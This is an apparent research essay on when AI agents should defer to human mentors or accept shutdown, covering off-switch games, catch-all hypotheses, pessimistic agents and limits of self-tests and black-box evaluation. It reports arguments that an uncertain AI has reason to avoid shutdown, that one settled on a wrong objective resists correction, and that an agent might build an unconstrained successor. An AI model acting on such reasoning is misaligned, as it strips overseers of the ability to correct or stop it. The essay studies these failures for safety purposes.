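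The essay considers an AI that thinks any of three objectives might be the true one and believes that people know which. Suppose the three are equally likely. The AI could achieve 10 units on whichever objective it pursued, but none on the other two, and people working alone would achieve 6 on the true one. If the AI guesses, it can expect about 3.3, so letting people shut it down looks better. But if it first watches people until it knows the true objective, it can achieve nearly 10. It has to keep running to do that, so it has a reason to avoid being shut down while it is still uncertain.

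Making human behaviour uninformative would remove the benefit of watching people, but it would also undermine the AI's reason to defer to them. If people's actions fit all three objectives and still serve each of them well, the AI could probably find an action that serves all three even better. Uncertainty that no evidence can resolve does not help either, because the AI would average over it and act as if it had one fixed objective.

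*The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the researchers who devised the off-switch game had themselves noticed that a robot with another source of the same information may prefer to disable the switch, learn, and only then decide.

Defenders of assistance games reply that an AI in this position would be right, because if it has learned what people want and can achieve 10 where they would achieve 6, shutting it down would be a mistake by people's own standards. The argument is worrying only if the AI learns the wrong objective, either because its hypothesis class omits the true one or because its model of how behaviour reflects preferences is wrong. The disagreement is then about realizability. The essay argues that nobody knows how to write a prior that would reliably lead to the right objective, and that an AI that settles on a wrong one will resist correction as firmly as if its designers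 had given it that objective.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an agent is right not to defer even though nobody's model is wrong. An AI has written code to delete some files, and the code works properly on only one of two versions of the operating system. The AI knows which version the code suits, the person knows which version the computer runs, and all four combinations are equally likely.

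| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person does best by allowing the code only on version 2.0, which gives an average of 1. If the AI runs code for version 1.0 without asking and asks only about the other kind, the average is 1.75. Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the person more information can make the AI defer less often. But if the AI can tell the person everything it has observed, it loses nothing by always deferring. A refusal to defer is therefore not by itself evidence of a wrong model, but it is much harder to justify when the agent can share its information.

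The essay asks what could make a fully updated AI expect its reasoning to be wrong, since it would already have accounted for seeing people approach the shutdown button. A predictive check offers a partial answer, because it can reject the whole hypothesis class without proposing a better objective. But the agent would have to let the check overrule its calculation of what is best, which would count handing over control as a loss. By the logic of Carey's detour, the agent would then have a reason to avoid situations in which the check might trigger a handover.

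One way around this is to design an agent whose deference doesn't depend on uncertainty. *The Veto Variable* describes the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal for an agent with incomplete preferences. The agent is neutral between shorter and longer runs, so it can accept shutdown without doubting its objective.

In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024), a talk given while working on AI safety at Google DeepMind, Anca Dragan, a co-author of both robot studies, recalled worrying that a robot told to clean a room would not know to spare a house of cards. Language models now know such things, but Dragan's newer worry is that training may still give them a different goal. A test of whether any hypothesis explains the human would not detect a different goal, because the model could still understand the human perfectly well.

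## The case for doubt inside the prior: a catch-all hypothesis

An agent that defers because a test failed lets the test override its own calculation of what is best. This conflict does not arise if the agent's prior assigns some probability to all its models being wrong. The agent then includes this doubt in its calculation, along with its other beliefs, and defers when deferring has the higher expected value.

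The physicist Edwin Jaynes argues that improbable data count against a model only if some rival makes them more probable. His example, in a passage of his probability textbook called *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, is a woman who guessed right 25.4% of the time when chance predicts 20%. She made so many guesses that chance alone would almost never produce this result. He says a reasoner should still ask whether the result is just as improbable if she is telepathic. Similarly, any particular sequence of 1,000 fair coin tosses has a probability of about 10^−301, so its improbability is no reason to think the coin unfair. If evidence against one hypothesis is always evidence for another, a reasoner needs that other hypothesis in its prior.

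The philosopher Abner Shimony defended a principle of open-mindedness in a 1970 essay. *Vindication*, his reply to a critic, restates the principle that every seriously proposed hypothesis should start with enough probability to have a chance of acceptance by the end of the investigation. For hypotheses that nobody has proposed yet, the 1970 essay suggested a catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the listed models is true. This report calls the catch-all's prior probability the reserve.

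### The probability of heads given "something else"

The main difficulty came up in a discussion published in 1962, which Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard* (2015) reprints. The statistician Leonard Savage said that anyone can complete a list of hypotheses by adding "something else". His example was the melting point of californium. Asking for it assumes that the element has one, although it might turn straight from solid to gas.

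George Barnard, another statistician, asked how probable it is that a penny lands heads given "something else". Bayes' rule needs this number. If C is the catch-all, M stands for all the listed models together and ε is the reserve, then after data x

P(C | x) = ε P(x | C) ÷ [ε P(x | C) + (1 − ε) P(x | M)]

Each listed model M gives a likelihood P(x | M), but P(x | C) is undefined, because C is defined only as the listed models all being false. Without P(x | C), the agent cannot compute the posterior probability of C or of any listed model, since the denominator they share includes P(x | C).

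Savage conceded that this likelihood would be vague, but he thought the catch-all workable for anyone who could believe in good faith that "something else" was rather improbable. A misspecified agent would easily meet that condition, since its confidence grows with the data whether or not its models are true. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed setting ε aside and treating every other probability as conditional on the remaining 1 − ε. Barnard answered that ε could be anything up to 1, and that two probabilities of one third, calculated from different lists of alternatives, need not justify the same action. A trigger that fires when confidence drops below 90% has this problem, because 90% on a short list of models may be a much weaker reason to act than 90% on a long one.

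The philosopher Wesley Salmon argued in *The Appraisal of Theories* that finding the catch-all's likelihood would require predicting the future course of science. He advised scientists to compare the theories they have and not to judge any of them alone. That advice is of little use to an agent deciding whether to defer, because the agent needs to know whether its best model is good enough.

Philosophers disagree about whether the catch-all is a meaningful hypothesis. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson argue that an agent cannot conceive of "all other ways the world might be", since by assumption it cannot describe some of them. They accept a more modest version for agents that know they may be overlooking something, in which the catch-all is a placeholder for a broad class of possibilities that the agent expects to be able to specify later. De Canson, by contrast, defends catch-all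 propositions in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* and argues that orthodox Bayesianism handles new possibilities particularly well.

### Leaving the likelihood undetermined

One response is to accept that there are no numbers to assign to the catch-all. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, describe two versions of this approach, which they call open-minded Bayesianism. In the "vocal" version, the agent writes symbols for the catch-all's prior and likelihood but never gives them values. In the "silent" version, the agent leaves the catch-all out and treats all probabilities as conditional on the list of hypotheses being complete. Either way, the agent can still compute the ratio of the probabilities of any two listed hypotheses, because the unknown terms cancel.

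Their example is a food inspector who tests five dishes from a restaurant with strips that detect salmonella. She assumes that 1% of dishes are infected in a careful kitchen and 20% in a careless one. All five strips come out positive, which has a probability of 10^−10 for a careful kitchen and 0.00032 for a careless one. If the two kinds of kitchen were equally likely beforehand, the odds are now more than three million to one that this kitchen is careless. But the result is so unlikely even for a careless kitchen that she thinks of a third hypothesis, that the strips were contaminated.

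Leaving the catch-all's likelihood undetermined does not give the agent a trigger for deference. Suppose the inspector fixes the reserve at 0.1% and allows the catch-all's likelihood to be anything from 0 to 1. After five positive strips, the probability of the catch-all ranges from 0 to 86%. The upper end rises with more data even if the model is right. For an agent whose only model is a fair coin, it passes 50% after ten tosses, whatever the tosses are. An agent that deferred whenever the upper end was high would soon defer all the time, and one that waited for the lower end to rise would never defer, because the lower end stays at 0.

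Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that their framework yields only conditional beliefs. They also treat the decision to look for a new hypothesis as external to the model, and suggest that a score of how well the current hypotheses predict might prompt it. The inspector's reason for looking amounts to a predictive check. With equal priors, five positive strips is the least probable result, with probability 0.00016, so Box's α is also 0.00016. An open-minded Bayesian of this kind still uses a test that lies outside its probabilities.

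### Giving the catch-all a predictive model

The agent could instead make up a likelihood for the catch-all. Suppose the coin agent from the alternating-bits example reserves 0.1% for the catch-all and leaves the rest on the coin model with its uniform prior. The most neutral catch-all gives every sequence of the same length the same probability. After 1,000 alternating bits, it gives the observed sequence a probability of 2^−1,000. The coin model gives it about 25 times less, because it spreads its probability over all possible biases. The catch-all therefore rises from 0.1% to only about 2.5%.

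Even this small rise isn't due to the alternation. Treating every sequence as equally likely is the same as predicting a fair coin, which is already in the agent's class. The probability would reach the same 2.5% after any stream with 500 ones, including one from real coin tosses.

If every tenth bit were 0 and the rest 1, the coin model would be just as wrong, but it would fit the share of 1s and predict far better than the catch-all. After 1,000 bits, the catch-all's probability would be about 10^−161, so the agent would be almost certain that one of its models was true, even though none of them was.

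A more specific catch-all works much better on the stream it was designed for. The table gives four versions, each with a reserve of 0.1%.

| What the catch-all expects | Alternating stream: bit at which it passes 50% | Stream 0, 0, 1, 1…: probability after 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence equally likely | About 1.6 million | 2.5% |
| Each bit depends on the previous one, in an unknown way | 16 | 0.008% |
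| A switch with probability 0.9 | 12 | Practically 0 |
| Strict alternation, starting with 0 | 9 | 0 |

The third version passes even odds at the twelfth bit, but it is now an ordinary hypothesis about switching and no longer covers everything the agent has not thought of. An agent that gave it the whole reserve would have none left for other possibilities. A universal prior, which includes every computable pattern, would avoid choosing among such hypotheses, but no agent can compute one exactly.

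For any specific alternative A, Bayes' rule can be written in terms of odds:

posterior odds of A over M = prior odds of A over M × [P(x | A) ÷ P(x | M)]

The ratio in brackets is the wealth of a bettor who stakes money on A's forecasts against the agent's own, which is an e-process. If the agent reserves ε for A and defers when A's probability reaches c, it defers when the bettor's wealth reaches

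[c ÷ (1 − c)] × [(1 − ε) ÷ ε]

If the agent reserves 0.1% of its prior for the catch-all and defers when the catch-all's posterior probability reaches 2%, deference requires a Bayes factor of about 20. The agent is therefore running a sequential test with a chosen alternative and a false-alarm limit of about 5%, averaged over its prior. The coherent reasoner and the tester do the same arithmetic, and either way someone has to choose the alternative.

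The Bayesian agent also changes its forecasts as the odds change. After 20 alternating bits, it gives the switching hypothesis a probability of 99.6% and expects the next bit to switch with a probability of nearly 0.9. By then it has little need of its mentor, because the alternative favored by the test has also corrected its forecasts. Deference matters most when the prior contains no such alternative, because the agent then has only a vague catch-all, whose probability hardly changes in response to the error.

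### Taking probability from the catch-all

If a mentor who takes over supplies the missing hypothesis, the agent needs a rule for adding it. John Earman's *Bayes or Bust?* (1992) describes new theories as "shaven off" from the catch-all, which reserves probability for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* describes the same step in medical diagnosis, where a newly discovered disease becomes an explicit hypothesis instead of part of the catch-all.

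Wenmackers and Romeijn have the inspector assign a prior to contaminated strips after she has seen the evidence, and then apply that evidence. With equal priors for all three hypotheses, contaminated strips become 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. Even with a prior of 1%, and the rest divided equally between the other two, the odds would be about 63 to 1 in favor of contaminated strips over a careless kitchen. This is an advantage over a bare predictive check, which would reveal that something was wrong but not how to use the evidence she already has.

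Earman worried that each new theory would have to start with a smaller prior probability than the last. If each took half of what remained of a 0.1% reserve, the tenth would start with a prior of about one in a million. If the switching hypothesis were that tenth theory, it would pass even odds on the alternating stream at the 23rd bit instead of the 12th, so the delay is modest when the evidence is strong.

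How the probabilities of the old hypotheses should change is more controversial. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, study awareness growth, in which someone becomes aware of new possibilities. Their rule keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities the same, and Wenmackers and Romeijn apply a similar one. Steele and Stefánsson give counterexamples. In one, someone sees their partner, who claimed to be working late, enter their best friend's house, and concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend points out that they may be planning a surprise party. This should make an affair less likely relative to an innocent friendship, but the rule keeps their ratio fixed.

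The inspector's case has the same feature when she asks whether the kitchen is careless. If the strips were contaminated, the results are no evidence about the kitchen, so the odds that it is careless should fall from over three million to one to roughly even. An agent that only scaled down its old probabilities when its mentor supplied a new hypothesis could keep conclusions that the hypothesis had undermined.

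New hypotheses can also fit the old data too well. In a comment on the Error Statistics post, Michael Lew imagines ten coin tosses and the hypothesis that a demon fixed each one in advance. The demon hypothesis gives the observed sequence a probability of 1, compared with 1/1,024 for a fair coin. Even with a prior of 1%, it would then be favored over the fair coin by about 10 to 1. The next toss may refute it, but someone can then propose a demon that fixed all eleven.

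*On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) proves that under Wenmackers and Romeijn's proposal, a Bayesian's predictions are no longer guaranteed to converge to those of the true hypothesis once that hypothesis has been proposed. The guarantee fails because false hypotheses fitted to past data can be added without end. The paper restores it by limiting the priors of new hypotheses and giving each one the same likelihood on past data as the agent's own forecasts had. A new hypothesis can then gain probability only through its predictions of later data.

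The repair makes learning from a mentor slower. The five strips the inspector has already used would not count as evidence for contaminated strips, so she would have to test more dishes. Each further positive result would multiply the odds of contaminated strips over a careless kitchen by five. If a mentor suggested the switching hypothesis after twelve alternating bits and the agent gave it a prior of 0.1%, the hypothesis would pass even odds at the 24th bit.

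### How large the reserve should be

For a specific alternative, the size of the reserve matters surprisingly little. The table uses the hypothesis that bits switch with probability 0.9.

| Reserve | Likelihood ratio needed for even odds | Bit at which the alternating stream reaches it | Limit on ever reaching it if the coin model is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 4 | 11% |
| 1% | 99 | 8 | 1% |
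| 0.1% | 999 | 12 | 0.1% |
| 0.0001% | 999,999 | 23 | 0.0001% |

Under Shimony's condition, the minimum size of the reserve depends on how long the agent can watch. After 20 alternating bits, the likelihood ratio is about 262,000, so an alternative with a prior below one in 262,000 could not reach even odds in that time. But Shimony also warns that letting suspicion of unspecified errors undermine every check would block inquiry altogether.

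The size matters much more when the catch-all has no predictive model, because the reserve then stays where the designer put it. Suppose acting is worth 1 if a listed model is true and −L if none is, while asking the mentor is worth 1 − k in either case, where k is the cost of asking. If P is the probability of the catch-all, asking is better when

P > k ÷ (1 + L)

With k at 0.01 and P fixed at 0.1%, the agent asks if and only if the possible loss exceeds 9. This lets it defer before anything has gone wrong, for example before the first 0 in the stream where only every thousandth bit is 0. But it would ask just as often if the coin model were true, however much data it had collected.

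The agent could set the reserve from experience. Steele and Stefánsson describe work by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin in which the probability a person gives to the unforeseen depends on how often they have met it before. If a mentor had found no missing hypothesis in 2,000 earlier tasks, a standard estimate of the chance of one in the next task would be about 1 in 2,000, and the agent would ask only when the possible loss exceeded 19. The estimate depends on the mentor having noticed any missing hypotheses and on the next task being like the earlier ones.

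The loss L also has to be based on something other than the hypothesis itself, since a hypothesis without content does not determine how bad things would be if it were true. Steele and Stefánsson consider a policy-maker deciding whether to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. She prefers to go ahead under every outcome she can name, but abstains because she expects the outcomes she cannot name to be bad. They suggest that she could base this expectation on how often major technologies have caused unforeseen harm.

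Karni and Vierø (2016) also assign a utility to consequences that the decision-maker cannot yet imagine. Steele and Stefánsson report that in Karni and Vierø's later work, this utility reflects how much the decision-maker likes surprises. An agent that expected pleasant surprises would have a negative L and might never ask. It could explore instead of deferring even if it assigned a large probability to all its models being wrong.

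## Pessimistic agents that hand over in novel situations

An agent could do without a catch-all hypothesis if its prior covered every possibility. Researchers studying idealised agents with unlimited computing power have designed some that have such priors and expect new situations to go badly. If one of its hypotheses is sure to be true, such an agent can use its own forecast of future reward to decide when to call its mentor, so it needs no separate test for misspecification.

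### A prior over every computable environment

Ray Solomonoff published the idea behind these universal priors in 1964. The hypotheses are all the programs that can read an agent's actions and return observations and rewards. An environment whose shortest program is k bits long gets a weight of 2^−k, so simpler environments start with more probability.

The class therefore contains strict alternation from the start, without the designer having to think of it. If the program for strict alternation were 20 bits longer than the program for a fair coin, the two hypotheses would have equal posterior weight after 20 alternating bits.

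AIXI maximises expected reward under this kind of prior, and may earn reward in ways its designers never intended. But the prior also gives grounds for caution, because for every environment and every event that a program can recognise, the class includes a twin that behaves identically until the event happens and becomes disastrous afterwards.

Cohen and Hutter (2020) were the first to build an agent on this fact, in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. At each step, the agent collects world-models, most probable first, until they cover a share β of its posterior, such as 95%. It then picks the policy with the best worst-case reward among those models. It tends to ask its mentor when the mentor's policy looks much better than its own, and always asks when every policy might earn nothing. They proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that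 its chance of asking falls to zero.

Their safety theorem concerns an event E that has never happened. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause it is at most

(1 − β) ÷ w(E-twin)

where w(E-twin) is the prior weight of the true environment's twin, in which all rewards are zero once E has happened. If this weight is 2^−30, keeping the risk below 1% means that the agent can ignore only about one part in 100 billion of its posterior. A long initial period under the mentor's control would relax this requirement, because the data would raise the weights of the true environment and its twin together.

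### The Golden Handcuffs agent

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) replaces the worst-case calculation with a simpler method. The agent maximises ordinary expected reward, but its prior allows rewards as low as −L, although real rewards always lie between 0 and 1. After long experience of good rewards, the agent has, by its own estimate, little to gain from a new scheme and much to lose.

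The agent measures its prospects by the value

V = (1 − γ) × expected sum of (r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …)

where r₀ is the next reward and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The factor 1 − γ puts V on the same scale as a single reward. At each step t, the agent does the following:

1. If a mentor is in the middle of a trial run, the mentor chooses the action.
2. Otherwise, the agent computes the highest value that any policy could achieve under its beliefs. If this is −1 or less, a mentor chooses the action for this step.
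3. With probability t^(−1/3), the agent starts a trial run, in which a randomly chosen mentor acts for ln t ÷ [6(1 − γ)] steps.
4. If no mentor is in control, the agent takes the action with the highest expected value.

The trial runs let the agent learn what its mentors know without exploring on its own, and they become less frequent only slowly. With γ at 0.9, the agent has a 1% chance of starting a run at the millionth step, and each run lasts about 23 steps, so mentors are still in control about 19% of the time. By the billionth step, this falls to about 3%.

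The rule in step 2 is the safety trigger, and a small probability of disaster is enough to set it off. If the agent gives probability p to receiving −L from now on, its value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p, so it hands over whenever p is at least 2 ÷ (L + 1), which is about 2% for L = 100. Unlike the probability of a catch-all hypothesis without a predictive model, p rises when something new happens.

### A limit on safety hand-overs

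Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if real rewards are never negative, the expected number of steps at which the safety trigger fires, over the agent's whole life, is at most

L ÷ (1 − γ) × ln(1 ÷ w)

where w is the prior weight of the true environment. With L = 100, γ = 0.9 and w = 2^−20, this is 1,000 × 13.86, or about 13,900 steps.

The limit exists because each time the agent expects a possible negative reward and none arrives, the hypotheses that predicted it lose weight. The true environment starts with weight w and does not lose weight in this way on average, so the probabilities the agent gives to a negative reward at the next step add up to at most ln(1 ÷ w) in expectation. This limit grows in proportion to how far ahead the agent forecasts, which gives the factor 1 ÷ (1 − γ). The factor L appears because a larger possible loss lets a smaller probability set off the trigger.

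The agent also learns to do about as well as its best mentor, or better, on all but roughly T^(2/3) of its first T steps. However, the constants are so large that, with one mentor and the same L, γ and w, the bound on the agent's shortfall isn't useful until after more than 10^17 steps.

### Why novelty revives hypotheses of disaster

Suppose a warehouse robot has worked for a year without leaving the building. One variant of its best hypothesis adds only a disaster after the first box the robot lifts, and that variant lost all its weight on the first day. Another adds only a disaster after the robot's first exit. The year's data cannot have lowered this second variant's odds relative to the best hypothesis, because the two have made identical predictions so far. The second variant hardly affects the value of working indoors, but it counts fully against any plan that takes the robot outside.

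How much the novelty counts depends on how easily a program can pick out the new moment. Ebtekar and Cohen consider programs that read the agent's history and halt at some point. Let M be the probability that a program made of random bits halts exactly at the present moment. M is high if a short program can halt there, for example by halting at the first exit.

The proof combines any environment with any halting program. The combined environment copies the original until the program halts, and then pays −L forever. Combining them takes a fixed number of extra bits, c, so after any history the agent's probability of permanent disaster is at least 2^−c × M. The safety trigger must therefore fire when

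M ≥ 2^(c+1) ÷ (L + 1)

The same argument applies just after a possible action, so the agent never chooses an action that would raise M to this level.

K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that can tell whether an event E has just occurred. If L is at least 2^(K(E)+C), where C is a constant that doesn't depend on E, the agent's own policy never triggers E before a mentor does. If L is 100 times this threshold, mentors have to trigger E nine times before the agent can.

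A higher L broadens the safety guarantee but weakens the limit on hand-overs. With L = 100, the guarantee covers only events for which K(E) + C is below seven bits, which probably excludes every event of interest. To cover events for which K(E) + C is 30 bits, L must be about 1.1 billion, which raises the limit on safety hand-overs from 13,900 steps to about 150 billion. These are worst-case figures, and Ebtekar and Cohen expect that only experiments can show whether a practical balance exists.

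This measure of novelty can make the agent more wary at a step even if nothing has changed. A program can also halt at a given step number, and a round number such as 1,048,576 (2^20) has a short description, so the agent is more wary at that step than at most of its neighbours. This could help in the stream where only every thousandth bit is 0, because the first 0 arrives at a round number. But the values of M along any history add up to less than 1, so the agent cannot treat every step as novel.

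### What the guarantees assume

The two guarantees rely on realizability to different degrees. The limit on hand-overs contains ln(1 ÷ w), which is infinite if the prior gives the true environment no weight. The safety proof requires only that the prior contain all the twins, whether or not it contains the true environment. An agent whose environment lay outside the class, perhaps because it contained another agent of the same kind, would still avoid simple unprecedented events, but it could call its mentor indefinitely. Cohen and Hutter's safety bound, by contrast, depends on the true environment's weight.

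The guarantees also depend on how the mentors behave. The agent's protection against an event weakens once a mentor has caused it. Ebtekar and Cohen add that each mentor takes over a situation shaped by the past actions of other policies, so a mentor who would never cause an accident alone might cause one after taking over halfway through another policy's plan.

The agent cannot tell good novelty from bad, so if a result is beyond every mentor and easy to recognise, the agent will avoid it just as it avoids a catastrophe. It can still improve on a mentor by choosing better among familiar actions. In an example from Cohen and Hutter, a mentor picks heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads earns twice as much. Their agent learns to pick heads more than half the time.

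The Golden Handcuffs agent has no reason to avoid hand-overs, because it plans as if it would never hand over. Ebtekar and Cohen warn, however, that the agent might build a successor that lacks the handcuffs and that a mentor could not stop. Building one would be unprecedented, but the theorem rules it out only if a short enough program can recognise the act.

### Approximating an agent that no one can compute

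Since no computer can calculate the universal prior exactly, Cohen and Hutter suggest limiting the class to models that run within a given amount of time and memory. Their proof still works if the class contains the true environment and, for every model and every event of concern, the corresponding twin. Other rules for asking a mentor need only a short list of models, but the list must include the true one.

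A cruder approximation could lose both. Suppose the coin agent's class contains only coins and, for each future step, a twin in which disaster occurs at that step. If the twins share a tenth of the prior, with weights proportional to 1 ÷ [n(n + 1)] for step n, the agent's probability of disaster at the next step is about one in nine million after 1,000 bits. That probability would be the same whether the bits alternated or came from a real coin, because no twin refers to their order. A designer who cannot include every event must choose which ones get twins, much as a statistician must choose the statistic for a predictive check.

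Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, analyses a milder problem, in which a learned model imitates a mixture that does contain the true environment. Let b be the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the ideal mixture give to any outcome of a run, under any policy the agent might consider. Let ζ be the error from imperfect planning. For a trigger at threshold θ, the approximate agent makes the same decision to defer as the ideal one whenever

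|V − θ| > (L + 1) b + ζ

where V is the ideal agent's value. An agent that raises its threshold to θ + (L + 1)b never misses a hand-over that the ideal agent would make.

This margin soon exceeds the range of possible values as b or L grows. With L = 100 and b = 0.01, the safe threshold rises from −1 to 0.01, so the agent still acts alone when it expects good rewards. With b = 0.02, the threshold rises to 1.02, above the highest possible value, so the agent always defers. Even for a policy that the training data covered perfectly, the bound guarantees a b of 0.01 only if the model's average error over a whole run is below about 0.0003 bits. If L is a billion, b must be below about two in a billion for the agent ever to act alone.

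Average error is also a poor measure of a model's accuracy in novel situations. Suwandi proves that if a situation arose in one training run in 10,000, the model's error from that point on can be up to 10,000 times the average. There is no guarantee for situations that never arose in training, which are the ones in which a pessimistic agent most needs to hand over. For infinitely many computable environments, the worst-case prediction error grows in proportion to 2^K, where K is the length of the environment's shortest program.

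Matching the ideal agent's hand-overs is not enough for safety either. In one of Suwandi's examples, two environments are equally likely, and each rewards a different action. The ideal agent rates the two actions equally and takes the first. The approximate agent's learned model rates the second slightly higher, so it takes that one. Neither agent defers. In the environment that rewards the first action, the ideal agent never fails and the approximate one always does. The example depends on an exact tie, but it shows that the actions between hand-overs need their own safety guarantee.

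### A predictor without goals

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a system that estimates probabilities and does not pursue goals. They would train it to approximate the Bayesian posterior over statements in ordinary language and never reward it for the consequences of its answers. Its hypotheses are causal models written as programs of any length, with shorter ones more probable. Like the universal prior, the system assumes that at least one model in the class is correct. They defend this assumption by arguing that programs can express every known scientific model.

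They account for approximation error by adding a margin. If the predictor's answer is within δ of the true posterior, a user who needs the posterior to be below 1% should require an answer below 1% − δ. They also define a failure of caution, for one setting, as the predictor assigning a statement more than 95% when the posterior assigns it less than 90%. If training converges as they assume, such failures become vanishingly rare among the questions people ask. They acknowledge that the predictor may still be overconfident on rare questions, which is also where Suwandi's bounds are weakest.

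Before releasing an answer, the system compares the log-odds of a specified harm if it releases the answer with the log-odds if it withholds it. If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds by a set threshold or more, the system abstains. With a threshold of 0.7, it would withhold an answer that raised the probability of harm from 0.1% to slightly more than 0.2%. This rule assumes that silence is the safe default. Bengio and colleagues say that the threshold needs separate analysis where silence carries risks, and that an agent that acts needs a cautious fallback policy.

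The abstention rule responds to predicted harm, not to signs that the models are wrong. Bengio and colleagues accept that the posterior can be mistaken under misspecification, but their safety theorem measures harm by that posterior. If the model class contained only coins, more computation would bring the predictor closer to the coin agent's forecast of 0.5 for every bit of an alternating sequence. The margin δ would shrink towards zero while the forecast remained useless.

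## The case that self-tests are not enough: environments that look the same so far

A pessimistic agent defers in a new situation because its prior includes worlds where new situations lead to disaster. It can do this without having detected that it is in such a world. Sceptics of self-testing argue that there is often nothing to detect, because an agent with a disastrously wrong model can have exactly the same record so far as an agent whose model is right.

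### Why no trigger can tell the two apart

Two environments are observationally equivalent if they give the same probabilities to everything the agent has been able to observe so far. Call them μ and ν, and let h be a history, meaning all the agent's actions and observations up to now, including any answers from a mentor. The proof that no self-test separates μ from ν is short:

1. At each step, the agent's policy gives a probability to its action, and the environment gives a probability to the observation that follows. The probability of h is the product of all these numbers. The agent follows the same policy in both environments, so P_μ(h) and P_ν(h) can differ only through the observations.
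2. A trigger gives each history a probability f(h) of deferring. For a test with a fixed threshold, f(h) is 0 or 1. Predictive checks, e-processes and posterior probabilities all fit this description, because the agent computes them from h and from things its designer fixed in advance, such as the prior.
3. The trigger fires in μ with probability Σ P_μ(h) f(h), where the sum runs over all histories, and in ν with probability Σ P_ν(h) f(h).
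4. If μ and ν give every history the same probability, the two sums are equal, and so are the firing rates.
5. Otherwise, the rates differ by Σ [P_μ(h) − P_ν(h)] f(h). This sum is largest when f(h) is 1 for every history that is more probable in μ and 0 for all the others. It then equals the total variation distance between the two distributions. If that distance is at most δ, the firing rates differ by at most δ.

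Total variation distance, which *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) also uses, is the largest difference between an event's probabilities under two distributions. If a designer limits false alarms to 5% in a safe environment, the trigger fires at most 5% of the time in an equivalent but dangerous environment, and at most 15% of the time in a dangerous environment at a distance of 0.1 from the safe one.

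Suppose an agent controls a valve in a chemical plant. It has opened the valve 1,000 times, always with the liquid below 50 degrees, and nothing has gone wrong. This record fits both a world where the valve is safe at any temperature and a world where opening it above 60 degrees causes an explosion. The agent's only hypothesis is that the valve is always safe.

Its model passes every check in both worlds. The model predicted no explosions and none occurred, so a predictive check shows nothing unusual and the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. A model fitted to half the log predicts the other half. A bettor who expects explosions above 60 degrees makes the same forecast as the model at every opening below 50, so the bettor's wealth stays at one unit no matter how many such openings there are.

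If the gauge then shows 65 degrees for the first time, and that reading is equally likely in both worlds, any trigger still has the same chance of firing in each. The agent can notice that 65 is unlike anything in its log and defer for that reason, but it would do the same if the valve were safe, because no observation before the explosion distinguishes the two worlds.

### What a thousand clean trials establish

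Even below 50 degrees, the 1,000 clean openings in the log don't rule out an explosion. If each opening independently causes an explosion with probability p, the chance of 1,000 clean openings is (1 − p)^1,000. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so any smaller failure rate is compatible with the data at the 95% level. More generally, the rule of three puts the upper limit after n clean trials at about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If the valve's failure rate were at the upper limit, the chance of at least one explosion in the next 1,000 openings would be 95%.

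The rule assumes that future trials resemble the past ones. If only 50 of the openings took place between 45 and 50 degrees, and the agent considers that range separately, the upper limit there is about 6%. There have been no trials above 60 degrees, so the limit there is 100%.

A prior does not settle the matter either. After 1,000 clean openings, a uniform prior on p gives the next one a 0.1% chance of failing, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard "uninformative" prior, gives half that. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such priors can lead to conflicting conclusions when an event has never happened. It also argues that using a 95% upper bound to be cautious can backfire in later decisions, and recommends putting all the available information into the prior.

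If the valve has a small risk of failing below 50 degrees, tests there may miss it because they have low statistical power, which more data can solve. Suppose the valve fails once in 10,000 openings at any temperature. A test on 1,000 openings has less than a 10% chance of seeing a failure, but a test on 30,000 has a 95% chance. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) shows that if two systems differ by at most ε on each sample, N samples raise the chance of telling them apart by at most Nε, so when ε is zero, no number of samples helps. The paper, which is about detecting tampering with deployed language models, proves that for any finite set of test inputs, an altered system exists that gets the same verdicts as the original, for instance one that misbehaves only on an input missing from the tests.

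An evaluator can also face dangerous conditions that are rarer in testing than in use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* considers this problem when the evaluator cannot see data from use. If a dangerous condition appears in one test in 100,000 but in one real case in 100, then 1,000 tests have at most a 1% chance of including it, and the system will probably encounter it within its first few hundred real cases.

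### Larger classes and harmless experiments

A larger hypothesis class would let the agent represent the explosive world, but not detect it. The log fits both worlds equally well, so their odds stay at the prior, just as the warehouse robot learned nothing about its first exit from a year indoors. Ebtekar and Cohen's Golden Handcuffs agent could hand over at 65 degrees because of that prior, but it would be equally cautious in the safe world.

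Enlarging the class also adds worlds that call for the opposite action. The valve might release pressure, so that leaving it shut above 60 degrees would cause the explosion. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call the general version the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and nothing in the agent's experience shows which is which.

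Critics can fairly reply that the same argument would justify stopping for absurd possibilities. A world in which the valve explodes at the 1,001st opening below 50 degrees also fits the data so far, but no sensible operator would stop for that reason. Every inference from experience favours some worlds over others that fit the data equally well. The proof shows that the data cannot supply this preference, but not that every such world deserves to be taken seriously. It matters which assumption supplies the preference, and whether anyone can check it.

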